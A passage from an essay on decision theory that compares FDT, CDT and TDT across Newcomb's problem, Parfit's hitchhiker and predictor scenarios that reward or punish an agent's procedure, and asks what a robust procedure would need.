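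The symmetry argument also depends on which problems are paired. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* pairs Newcomb's Revenge with Newcomb's Apology, and their effects on the score cancel. Schwarz considers the Revenge analogous to Newcomb's problem. If the Revenge and Newcomb's problem have equal weight and the Apology has none, CDT leads by $1,000 times that weight. The argument therefore can't settle the dispute between FDT and CDT unless the two sides first agree which problems mirror each other.

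The weight on Newcomb's problem is just as uncertain. The post answers the charge that the problem is contrived by citing Parfit's hitchhiker, and adds that people constantly reveal which rules they follow. A commenter replied that FDT wouldn't pay a human driver, because a person who reads faces isn't running anything close to the hitchhiker's algorithm. If so, FDT and CDT earn the same from such drivers, and these encounters add nothing to n. Wyeth also suspects that FDT outperforms CDT in very few situations unless the agents are simple programs that can be copied perfectly.

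Wei Dai's view is that agents should be compared on the problems they can actually expect, which avoids the search for symmetries. Schwarz agrees at least that without information about the world, nobody can say whether one-boxers do better. A builder who expects her agent to deal mainly with people who simulate it should make n large, and one who expects enemies of FDT to inspect it should make w larger than v. Two builders with different expectations can rightly choose different agents. Dai's approach seems best for builders, but it ranks agents for a particular environment and leaves open which theory chooses correctly.

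### What a robust procedure would need

To do well when people reward or punish its workings, a procedure has to detect that they are doing so. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* offers a version of FDT that checks for this. This version starts from what CDT would do, then looks for processes that would reliably match the agent's decisions, such as a simulation of her. It departs from CDT only if it finds one that she can exploit. Let p be the probability that such a match is real, and suppose that the opaque box is otherwise empty.

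One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes, as CDT recommends: $1,000

She takes one box if p is above one in a thousand. If the predictor only checks which theory she uses, her choice wouldn't change the prediction, so she takes both boxes. Taking both is correct in Discrimination, but if Omega punishes her version of FDT, she still gets only $1,000, even if she notices the punishment.

She also needs a chance to change or commit herself before the inspection. Yudkowsky's self-modifying agents and the proposals about commitment both rely on this. *Pragmatic FDT* adds that she must be able to make the change. A hitchhiker who can't fake trustworthiness might still become willing to pay by concentrating on her gratitude to the driver. The inspector must also examine the agent as she is after the change, though these proposals don't state this as a requirement. If the inspector examines her original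 program instead, only the person who wrote it could have helped her.

The agent needs well-founded weights as well, because changing her procedure has costs elsewhere. Suppose that she can become a CDT agent only permanently. Let d be the chance that she will face Discrimination with a scan of her current program, and m the chance that she will later face Newcomb's problem. The change is worthwhile if

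d × $1,000,000 > c + m × $999,000

If the two problems are equally likely, the left side exceeds the second term on the right by only $1,000 × d, so almost any cost is too high. The scoring proposal and Dai's view both require weights, but neither gives a general method for finding them. With bad weights, she could give up a good procedure to avoid a scan that never happens.

Being hard to identify might help too, since Omega can't empty box B for TDT users if it can't tell who they are. This idea comes from the examples rather than from any of the proposals. But *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* points out that being predictable is sometimes an advantage, and that some agents might even want to eliminate anyone they can't predict. Suppose that Omega fills box B for people it can't read, while Newcomb's predictor leaves the opaque box empty for them. A TDT agent who hides her program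 gains $1,000,000 in Discrimination and loses $999,000 in Newcomb's problem. Ideally, she would hide her procedure while letting everyone see what she chooses. But her choices reveal something about her procedure, since an agent who takes one box at the usual stakes can't be following CDT.

Suppose that a procedure R recognises direct rewards, rewrites itself in time, uses accurate weights and is hard to read. Someone who helped to write R can still keep a copy of the original program and pay $1,000,000 to everyone who started with a different one. An agent that started with R will understand the situation but get nothing. Leaving that problem out doesn't make R dominant, because Skalse's construction produces a pair of boxes that defeats R without rewarding anyone for their procedure. A builder who gives both problems a tiny weight can still have good reason to choose R, but dominance doesn't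 depend on weights.
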